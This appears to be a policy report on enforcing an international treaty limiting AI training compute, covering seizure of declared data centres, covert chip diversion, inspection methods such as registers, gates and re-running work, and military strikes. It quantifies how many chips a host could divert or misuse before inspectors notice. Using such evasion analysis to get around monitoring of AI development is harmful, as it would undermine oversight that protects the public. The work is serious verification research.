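| Deal | Who has the building | Who runs the computing | Safeguards beyond export controls |
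|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (UAE) | G42 | Microsoft runs the cloud | Binding contract between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | American firms expected to run the AI systems | Partnership between the governments, details unsettled |
| Amazon–HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud, HUMAIN its own models | None disclosed |
| Nvidia–HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | None disclosed |

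The Nvidia–HUMAIN sites would be the easiest to seize, because Saudi Arabia would have no foreign operator to replace. The first delivery was to be 18,000 Blackwell chips. If the Emirates seized the site in the Microsoft deal, they would gain the building and the chips but lose the company that runs them. Microsoft has considered isolating the advanced chips and model weights in what it calls a "vault within a vault". The contract allows for financial penalties and arbitration in London, which might eventually compensate Microsoft but could not stop a training run.

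Stargate UAE would be the largest target. Its first phase alone was to hold around 100,000 Blackwell chips, each faster than an H100. Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates might receive up to 500,000 such chips a year, with four-fifths going to American firms operating there. If those firms really do run them, most of the country's chips would be at sites that are slow to take over.

Chavez warns that a host's sovereignty over the physical assets may override American influence. Washington could revoke export licences, but that would stop only future deliveries. A seized site might also be larger than anyone had assessed, because an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips could add a few thousand at a time, then another building, without triggering a new review of the whole site. Gulf money also helps to finance American AI companies, which might lobby against a firm response.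 But a Gulf state that seized a site would probably lose its supply of new American chips, and it has no comparable source at home.

### Taking chips at home

A government that seizes data centres on its own soil from its own companies avoids most of these obstacles. The staff are subject to its laws, and the best models may already be on site. In the United States it could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for fair compensation. Scher and colleagues mention this as a way to consolidate chips. Since 1931 the federal government has been able to take title by filing a declaration in court and depositing its own estimate of the value, with the final price settled later. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can also require companies to put certain government orders first. Such orders could give the government much of a site's computing without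 changing its owner, staff or guards.

Emergency powers are less certain. On 2 June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills, 55 days after he had done so. A court that moved as quickly today would stop the 58-day run three days before it finished, but a run shorter than 55 days would already be complete. In China, a company could not expect a court to overrule the party leadership.

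Such a seizure could change the balance of power inside the country even if the government never trained a new model. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI, and permitted models might already be good enough for some of that work. Rulers have traditionally needed many officials, analysts and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government that controls most of the country's AI chips needs fewer of these people, while its opponents, the press and rival companies lose access to the same tools. Consolidation makes the seizure easier because the government has fewer buildings to seize.

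The MIRI draft would do little to help those opponents. It does not require declared sites to stay privately owned, so nationalising one is not a violation if the inspectors keep their access. Parties may use force only to prevent the development or deployment of superintelligence, and the draft expressly rules out regime change as a purpose.

### North Korea and Nexperia

In the last days of 2002, North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and shut out the inspectors, who left the country on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Other governments saw all of this and spent the following years mainly negotiating. Broad United Nations sanctions came only on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and almost four years after the inspectors had left. Scher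 and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences did not stop the weapons programme. The UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but this has not brought the inspectors back.

The Dutch intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia drew a response within four days. Nexperia makes semiconductors for cars and electronics in Europe and Asia, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, according to *Chinese chip firm Wingtech files lawsuit against Nexperia Netherlands over control dispute* (Avcioglu, 2026). On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry barred Nexperia for a year from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. The ministry feared that technology and production would move to China, according to *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (IO+, 2026). A Dutch court then suspended the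 Chinese chief executive and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October, before the Dutch government announced its order on 12 October. Carmakers began to have supply problems. After talks with Beijing, the Dutch ministry suspended its order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, but the court's measures stayed in force.

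The Dutch authorities kept control of Nexperia's headquarters but not of its Chinese operations. Those operations stopped following instructions from the Netherlands in October 2025, and Nexperia says it still has no control over them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). In August 2026 a Chinese court froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries for three years. A Dutch court ordered Wingtech in November to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order has no legal effect in China, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

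More than a year after the intervention, the company's ownership is still unsettled. The court-appointed officials are looking for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech claims that the officials themselves proposed separating the Chinese operations.

Losing support from headquarters did not close the Chinese plants either. Global Times' *Chinese court accepts Wingtech lawsuit to restore control of Nexperia assets* reports Wingtech's allegation that the Dutch unit shut down IT systems and withheld financial data, including data about the Chinese business. The Chinese business has kept making chips and has been approving domestic suppliers of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut.

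The Nexperia dispute suggests that whoever holds a site's building has the advantage over whoever holds the legal title. In the Gulf, the host would hold the building. The parallel is imperfect because Nexperia's Chinese plants could turn to suppliers in China, and because factories may depend less on remote software than a cloud data centre does. Others also acted faster in the Nexperia case than in the North Korean one, because China could immediately withhold parts that European carmakers needed, whereas nobody could put pressure on North Korea as easily.

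### Whether openness protects

Supporters of consolidation can argue that its main safeguard is visibility, because a host that can't seize a site unseen will usually decide not to seize it. Iran offers some support for this argument. In April 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy think tank, judged that an Iranian attempt to build nuclear weapons was highly likely to be detected. It expected detection to almost guarantee an Israeli military response, perhaps joined by the United States, which Iran's leaders had worked hard to avoid. They seemed instead to be moving towards threatening to leave the NPT to gain bargaining power.

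Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States followed nine days later, so both were clearly ready to act. But Iran had not announced a decision to build a bomb, and other governments may have concluded that restraint does not guarantee safety. The visibility of a seizure deters a host government only if that government expects to be attacked for seizing a site and left alone otherwise.

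A warning is also useful only to those prepared to act on it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 but keep adding chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running, and each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated.

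If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. It could instead keep its chips and join the race. Destruction would bring certain and enormous economic losses, and it might not help China catch up, since the Americans could copy their new models elsewhere before the attack. Forethought therefore doubts that either government would carry out the threat unless it remained strongly convinced that a race would be unacceptably dangerous, and that conviction could weaken with a new president or a shift in public opinion. Finke similarly assumes that, where states cannot switch off one another's chips, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

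Hesitation would also become more dangerous as chips accumulated. Plan A would increase the world's computing power about a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, shortening a year-long process to about two weeks. Nobody has observed such an explosion, and these speeds are guesses. But the objection depends only on the weaker claim that governments may deliberate for longer than the forbidden work takes, and the training times already support that for smaller runs.

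### Why Plan A's authors fear open breakdown more than secret projects

The AI Futures Project considers an open breakdown of its own deal a greater danger than a covert project. One co-author puts the chance that the deal breaks down or significantly degrades in its first ten years at about 50%. Another puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties to act, at around 20%. With constant annual risk over ten years, these figures would equal 6.7% and 2.2% a year.

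The main reason for the difference is that a covert project would have few chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that Plan A's researchers think they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's computing power, and possibly neither government would attempt one on a significant scale. A breakdown, by contrast, could return both countries to racing with all the chips they had added during the pause. The researchers expect a breakdown to have slightly better outcomes than a successful covert project, by a factor of about 1.3, but they consider a breakdown 2.5 times as likely.

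These are a few people's judgements about a deal that does not exist. The 50% covers much besides seizure, including a gradual decay in which inspectors keep their access but governments stop enforcing the limits, so it is not an estimate of how likely a host is to take a declared site.

Critics of Plan A give political reasons to expect a breakdown. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would be least willing to concede the things that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives the two governments almost no procedure for settling disputes over permitted uses of computing, short of destroying each other's data centres. The MIRI draft provides for complaints,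 deadlines and sanctions, but its council works by consensus, so it could not call for those sanctions unless the United States and China agreed that one of them had cheated.

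## Assessing quiet diversion from a declared site

A host that fears the response to an open seizure could let the inspectors stay and secretly divert some of the site's computing power. It might move chips to a location the inspectors don't know about and use them there. Or it might leave every chip in its rack and pass off forbidden work as something permitted, such as running an older model for customers. Inspectors can discover missing chips by counting, but to discover mislabelled work they have to establish what the chips have been computing.

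Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their working paper, written mainly at the American research organisation RAND and not yet peer reviewed, adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors have two separate tasks: to account for all the computing at known data centres, and to confirm that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere. Doing one task well does not make up for doing the other badly, because a state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever the inspectors do worse. A state could also combine small violations of both kinds to carry out a forbidden run.

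### Chips that leave the site

The basic check is for inspectors to pick random entries from a register of every chip that should be at the site, then confirm that those chips are there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider registers and counts highly feasible within a year, since inspectors would need access but no new technology. (Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft.) The weak point is identifying each chip, because a plain serial number is poor evidence when a state is determined to cheat. They would prefer each chip to prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Many AI chips can already do some version of this, but it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that a reliable version would take one to three years.

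A count shows only which chips are on site that day. Monitored gates and cameras cover the time between counts, when chips could leave and return. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants around the clock. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a relevant missile. A person can carry an AI chip, so inspectors at a data centre would have to check people and parcels as well as lorries. Scher and Thiergart rate jointly monitored gates as highly feasible within two years, and think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if inspectors shared control of them.

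Data centres already have cameras as standard equipment, but inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips to see whether anyone removes, adds or alters one. The IAEA collects data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Inspectors who find a seal intact don't need to repeat an earlier count.

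Power readings are less helpful for detecting quiet diversion. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, so removing 1,000 chips would lower consumption by 1.3 megawatts, or 1%. Ordinary changes in workload could easily be larger. Comparing expected with actual consumption is also difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

A power draw of 1.3 megawatts would not reveal the hidden site that received the chips either, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and only about 500 of them exceed 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to track each chip from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres later. Inspectors have their best chance of detecting a diversion before the chips leave the declared site.

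### The accounting rules in the MIRI draft

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains three bookkeeping rules, each of which removes an innocent explanation for a missing chip.

Each state must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, which determine how useful a group of chips is for training. Without this baseline, a host could claim that a missing chip had never been there. But the register contains only what the state has declared, so inspectors still need the random counts to test it.

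The second rule covers chip transfers. A state must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body. Inspectors may watch the transfer, and if it is international, both countries must coordinate the route and receipt. A host therefore can't explain an empty rack by saying that the chips are on their way to another site. Moving chips unannounced is also a violation, so inspectors can report it without proving intent. In an emergency, a state may move chips for safety or security and report the transfer as soon as practicable, but inspectors must then verify it afterwards, when it is harder to establish what happened on the way.

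Under the third rule, broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Without this rule, a host with 100,000 chips could write off about 1,000 of them in two months without arousing suspicion, based on the rate of chip faults that Meta reported. The draft also bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them over.

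These rules work only if the records are accurate. If clerical mistakes make one entry in 1,000 wrong, inspectors who check 300 entries at an honest site have a 26% chance of finding a mismatch, the same as if 100 chips were missing. A single mismatch should therefore lead to a full count of the hall before anyone makes an accusation.

### What a check of 300 chips can find

Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are missing and inspectors check 300 inventory entries at random. By the sampling formula used earlier for altered chips, the probability that they find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

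The table below repeats the calculation for smaller and larger diversions. It also shows how long the missing chips would take to complete a run at the MIRI limit and the largest run considered earlier.

| Chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 117 days | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 95% | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 28 hours | 1.6 years |

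Counting chips works very well against a diversion meant for a frontier-size run. To finish 5 × 10^26 FLOP within a year, a host would need about 16,000 chips, or 16% of the site. Inspectors who checked 20 register entries would then have a 97% chance of finding a chip missing. A host that took 1,000 chips would need 16 years to finish the same run and would have to keep them hidden through dozens of register updates.

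A run of 10^24 FLOP, however, could finish between two monthly checks if it used 1,000 chips. Suppose instead that inspectors check 300 entries every week, spread evenly over the days. With 1,000 chips missing, they would find the first gap after a little over two days on average. The other parties might still need the 44 days allowed in the earlier example to decide and act, and the run would finish long before then. With 100 chips missing, inspectors would take about 23 days on average to find the first gap, but the run would have another 94 days to go, more than the 44 days the parties might need to stop it.

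The calculation covers only one site. A host with ten sites could lose 100 chips from each, and inspectors who judged every site separately would underestimate the total.

### Chips that stay and do forbidden work

When the chips stay at the site, inspectors have to check that the work matches what the operator declared. The MIRI draft lets operators run existing models and do work unrelated to AI. An operator may also carry out a training run in the monitored range if it first submits its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and if American and Chinese inspectors at the site then both approve the run in writing. The technical body can permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Each permission is useful to honest operators, but it adds a category of work that inspectors must be able to tell apart from forbidden training.

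The least intrusive check is the limit on connection speeds mentioned earlier, which makes large-scale training inefficient. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. A group could still answer users' questions in text. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the cables and watching them on camera, without seeing any code. They think this would be ready within a year. But it might hamper permitted services that handle images or video, and better methods of distributed training could make it ineffective.

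Sensors can also measure power use and network traffic. On their own, these readings would not reliably distinguish permitted from forbidden work if a well-funded state tried to deceive the inspectors. They are more informative when compared with a baseline, which an inspector establishes by reading the code while the site runs an approved workload and recording the power use and traffic it produces. After that, the inspector only has to compare new readings with the baseline, and asks to see the code again if they change. Scher and Thiergart expect that this method could be ready within two years, though making enough sensors for all the world's AI chips might take many months by itself.

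Re-running parts of the declared work gives much stronger evidence. The operator records its work in detail, including saved versions of the model, the training data, the settings and the starting value for any random choices. Inspectors select a few short segments, repeat them on other chips and check whether the results match. A match confirms that the operator did the work it declared, and the inspectors need only a small fraction of the original computing power. The difficulty is finding a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model or the code, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

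Inspectors would then do compute accounting, comparing the work they have confirmed with the total the chips could have done and checking whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. The comparison is never exact. For example, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator may honestly declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

Inspectors' margin of error is a serious problem when the limit is low. In 90 days, 100,000 chips can perform about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use 65% of that, which inspectors could hardly overlook. A run at the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.13%, equivalent to 130 chips running for the full 90 days. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the site's computing, the remaining 1% would be enough for seven such runs.

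Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether inspectors could verify uses of thousands of chips over several months, and they suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit. The smallest run that the MIRI draft prohibits is therefore well below the scale at which Baker and colleagues expect verification to work. They think on-chip features and devices that intercept traffic between chips might eventually let inspectors check smaller uses too.

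Running a permitted model for a forbidden purpose is even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors can tell much more easily whether someone is training a new model than whether someone is using an existing one to help with prohibited research. They did not think this mattered much with the models of 2025, but it may matter more with newer ones.

### How ready the checks are

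The ratings in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, who made them in late 2024 and assumed strong political support. "High" means that inspectors could probably put the check in place, but it might still miss a violation.

| Check | Chips that leave | Forbidden work on site | Feasibility and preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and random count | Yes | No | High, under 1 year |
| Secret identity key in each chip | Yes | No | High, 1–3 years |
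| Jointly monitored gates | Yes | No | High, under 2 years |
| Inspectors' cameras | Yes | Only changes to equipment | Cameras already standard in data centres |
| Sensors for power and traffic | Weakly | Partly | High, 1–3 years |
| Limits on connections | No | Large training runs only | High, under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of work | No | Yes | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Compute accounting | No | Above the margin of error | Medium, under 1 year |
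| Whistleblowers and other human sources | Yes | Yes | High, under 1 year |

Most checks on the chips themselves need little more than access and staff, but the strongest checks on workloads still need research. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built verification hardware and create a data centre that all sides had checked. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could circumvent both on-chip features and external monitoring devices until research has advanced considerably.

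Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think access can substitute for technology. If a host let inspectors read all the code, the inspectors could classify the work without any new device. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that agreements may have to cover it. Few such agencies would show their code to a rival's inspectors. The three reports share some authors, so an assessor should not count their agreement as three independent opinions.

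Where verification technology falls short and the technical body can't get enough assurance about what some chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires the host to switch them off and inspectors to keep confirming that they are off. Enforcing this would be hardest at the most secretive sites. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, and proposes more automated monitoring to compensate, but that monitoring depends on the least mature technology. An assessor should estimate the chance of detection separately for such sites, because a high national average would hide a low chance of detection at the weakest site.

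### What insiders could report

Whistleblowers could expose either kind of diversion, and governments could set up reporting channels quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban retaliation, void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The IAEA has no comparable protections, but it has benefited from outside information, such as the intelligence that led it to demand a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea.

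Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. If each person who knows about a diversion has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 50 people and 10% with five. Real accomplices would not act independently, since a host would choose people it trusts and could threaten all of them at once.

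Removing 1,000 chips would probably involve guards, drivers, technicians and the staff of a second site, while mislabelling work at the original site might involve only a few engineers. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be least helpful in detecting mislabelling, where the technical checks are also weakest. Interviews with staff could reveal inconsistencies, but they have the same limit, because a small group can more easily keep its accounts consistent.

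### A quantity that matters and a deadline for finding it

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, before a state could turn it into a weapon. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms. If the plutonium is separated and has not been in a reactor since, the agency aims to detect its loss within about a month.

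An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of chips in a similar way. Inspectors would have to discover a diversion early enough for others to stop the training run before it finished. The table below gives the largest diversion that inspectors could discover in time, again allowing 44 days after detection to decide and act, and assuming that training starts as soon as the chips are gone.

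| Time to detect the loss | 10^24 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 230 chips | 15,000 chips | All 100,000 chips |
| 90 days | 87 chips | 5,800 chips | 44,000 chips |

If inspectors detected every loss within a week, the other parties could stop any diversion meant for the largest run. For a run at the MIRI limit, they could stop it only if the host had taken about 230 chips or fewer. Relying on the 90-day register alone would reduce that number to 87. Faster decisions would help more than faster inspections here. If discovery took a week and governments decided and acted within another week, they could stop a diversion of up to about 830 chips.

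Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because inspectors can count them exactly. Nuclear plants process powders and liquids, which operators can measure only approximately, so small discrepancies are normal. But the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable. At the lowest rate of progress mentioned earlier, a threefold fall each year, the 230 chips would become 77 after one year.

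The comparison with plutonium fails altogether for work done on site, because misusing chips there doesn't change the inventory. When plutonium is stolen, an inspector who arrives late can still find the shortfall. But if a host misused 1,000 chips for 12 days in March, all 1,000 would be in their racks in April, and a perfect count would find nothing wrong.

Inspectors at a data centre depend on records made while the chips are running. They can recover from a camera failure at a nuclear store by measuring the material again to establish what is there. After a sensor failure at a data centre, they can check that the chips are still present, but no later measurement can establish what the chips did in the meantime. Since 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours, inspectors at a site of that size would have to treat a three-hour gap in the records as a possible violation.

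## Assessing strikes and sabotage against a declared site

If a host expels the inspectors or cannot account for its chips, other governments might attack the site. They could act quickly because they would already know where it was. A hostile government could use the same knowledge to destroy a data centre whose host had broken no rule.

### Why known locations help both enforcers and attackers

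Scher and colleagues argue that consolidation limits breakout because chips gathered in one place are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A state that expects to lose its chips before it can finish a forbidden model has little reason to start. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment, in which the violator succeeds but is punished afterwards.

Article XII of the MIRI draft calls such attacks Protective Actions, and they range from cyber operations to air strikes. Any party may take one on credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or is about to. The draft presumes that all unauthorised development above its limits has that aim, so a run slightly larger than 10^24 FLOP could justify force. The attacker should try sanctions and other pressure first, unless time is short, and must publicly explain what it is attacking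 and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

The executive council reviews an attack only after it has begun, and the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. A state whose site had followed the rules would therefore depend on the attacker's judgement of the evidence.

The register of chips would make an unjustified attack easier too, because the technical body must give Washington and Beijing everything it receives. Both governments could find the largest sites without help, but the register would also show them the smaller ones and how much of a rival's computing power each site held. Companies in range of an enemy currently prefer secrecy. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive says the company is reluctant to reveal the locations of all its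 Gulf sites in case "bad actors" find them.

### Power, cooling, buildings and chips

An attack on a site's grid connection stops the chips when backup power runs out, unless the site generates its own electricity. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and the utility took 27 days to repair them. Replacing a transformer can take far longer, as the average wait for a new power transformer in 2025 was 128 weeks, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. A host could restore power sooner by taking equipment or electricity from other users.

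Without cooling, chips have to shut down within minutes, though most would survive. In November 2025 a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on the CME futures exchanges for more than ten hours. Replacing bombed cooling equipment would take longer than restarting a faulty system, perhaps weeks or months.

Destroying the chips does the most lasting damage, especially to a host that cannot buy or make new ones. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. At that rate, replacing a 130-megawatt site that holds 100,000 H100s would cost at least $6.5 billion.

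| Target | What stops | Recovery in a known case | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Work that backup or on-site power cannot support | 27 days (Metcalf) | Building, chips and weights |
| Cooling | Nearly all computing | Over 10 hours, after a fault (Chicago) | Building, weights and most chips |
| Building | Part or all of the site | Unfinished after almost 8 months (Amazon in the Gulf) | Chips that escape fire and water |
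| Chips | Their computing power, permanently | As long as it takes to obtain new ones | Weights stored elsewhere |

Partial destruction does much more to stop a large training run than a small one. To make a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP take longer than a year, attackers would have to leave fewer than about 16,000 of the 100,000 chips working. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to leave fewer than about 32. Air strikes could plausibly destroy enough chips to delay the larger run that long, but attackers couldn't rely on them to delay the smaller one.

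### The data-centre attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones attacked data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS confirmed two direct hits in the United Arab Emirates and damage from a near miss in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Its status page listed structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April.

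More than six months later, AWS had restored only five computing services at its Abu Dhabi facility and five in Bahrain, while over 130 remained disrupted at each. In September it told customers that some of their data in both countries could not be recovered (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). AWS said most customers had already resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*). In late October, AWS still gave no date for full recovery (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026).

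A seized site might not stay closed for as long as AWS's Gulf sites. AWS was repairing buildings within range of further attacks and could serve its customers from elsewhere, so it had less reason to hurry than a host in the middle of a forbidden run. On the other hand, AI data centres tend to be much larger than ordinary cloud facilities like those in the Gulf, which makes them easier to hit.

The Russia-Ukraine war provides a second set of cases. From 23 September, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Ukrainian drones then hit three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex, at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Habertürk's *Yandex, veri merkezlerine saldırıların ardından finansal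 tahminlerini geri çekti* reports that Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and Kaluga lost part of its infrastructure. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought rebuilding could take months or years.

Yandex's services recovered much sooner than that. Their main functions were back by the end of October, and by 10 November engineers had restored access to 97.16% of customers' cloud data. The company told Meduza (*Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026) that the rest was lost because critical equipment was damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform.

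The attacks may not have destroyed any of Yandex's best AI hardware. Two of its three supercomputers were at Sasovo and the third was at Vladimir. Tom's Hardware initially thought the Sasovo machines had little chance of surviving the fire, but Inc. Russia later reported that all three were undamaged and that Yandex had moved them to new sites. That account appears to come from Yandex, which has reason to play down its losses. If it is true, the consequences for an agreement like MIRI's would be serious, because the three machines could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. This estimate assumes that they have the 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips Yandex announced in 2021, and that each chip runs at half its maximum speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

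Owners have responded to these attacks by spreading out their computing or trying to protect it. Yandex is moving to a more distributed system, and Ukraine is putting some of its digital infrastructure underground. The Emirates are considering replacing a planned five-gigawatt AI campus with a network of sites across the country, and officials have also suggested building underground.

An agreement could accommodate some of this. Inspectors can visit ten sites instead of one, and parties can declare locations to each other while keeping them secret from the public. But each additional site makes inspection more expensive, and burying sites deeper makes it harder for other states to stop a breakout by force. Fear of attack therefore gives owners a reason to resist the features that make consolidation enforceable.

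### What the host can save

A host that expects an attack can remove chips first. The MIRI draft gives it time to do so, because under the draft states should normally try sanctions before force. If a site held 100,000 chips in servers of eight, 100 teams each removing one server an hour would empty it in a little over five days. The host would need another place with enough power and cooling, which would be hard to find for all 100,000 chips but easy for a few hundred. About 390 chips, or 49 servers, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

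Model weights copied to another location would survive any attack on the site, so a strike near the end of a training run might leave the host with a usable but unfinished model.

The staff would probably survive too, and they know how to repeat the work. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. If so few people can do the work, losing them could delay a programme more than losing a building. Israel says it killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in its June 2025 attack on Iran. The MIRI draft lists chips, facilities and other assets as possible targets of Protective Actions, but not people.

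### Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, partly from Iraqi sources, that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret weapons programme. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which it could produce in buildings that were easier to hide. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The strike did deny Iraq one route to a bomb, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

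Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar on 6 September 2007 had a better outcome for the attacker. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have built another reactor. It cleared the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor, though the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. A government acting under the MIRI draft would have to make a public statement, and could stay silent only for as long as its security required.

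Syria had also relied on North Korean help that it could not easily replace. A host that depends on imported chips would have similar trouble replacing any it lost. China, which makes its own AI chips, would be better able to rebuild.

The June 2025 strikes on Iran badly damaged its enrichment plants but left inspectors knowing less about its uranium. Just before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which, if enriched further, would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's yardstick. In the days before American bombers hit the underground plant at Fordow, satellites photographed a line of lorries outside. Nobody has publicly established what the lorries carried. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July, and the last inspectors left two days later. Some returned in August, but not to the bombed enrichment sites. In November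 2025 the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the stockpile, meaning it could no longer match its earlier counts to whatever remained.

Inspections in Iraq were interrupted in a similar way. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before the American and British bombing campaign known as Desert Fox, and did not return until November 2002. Scher and colleagues cite both Desert Fox and the strikes on Iran as precedents for Protective Actions. Both show that governments have been willing to use force, but in both cases inspectors lost access for a long time.

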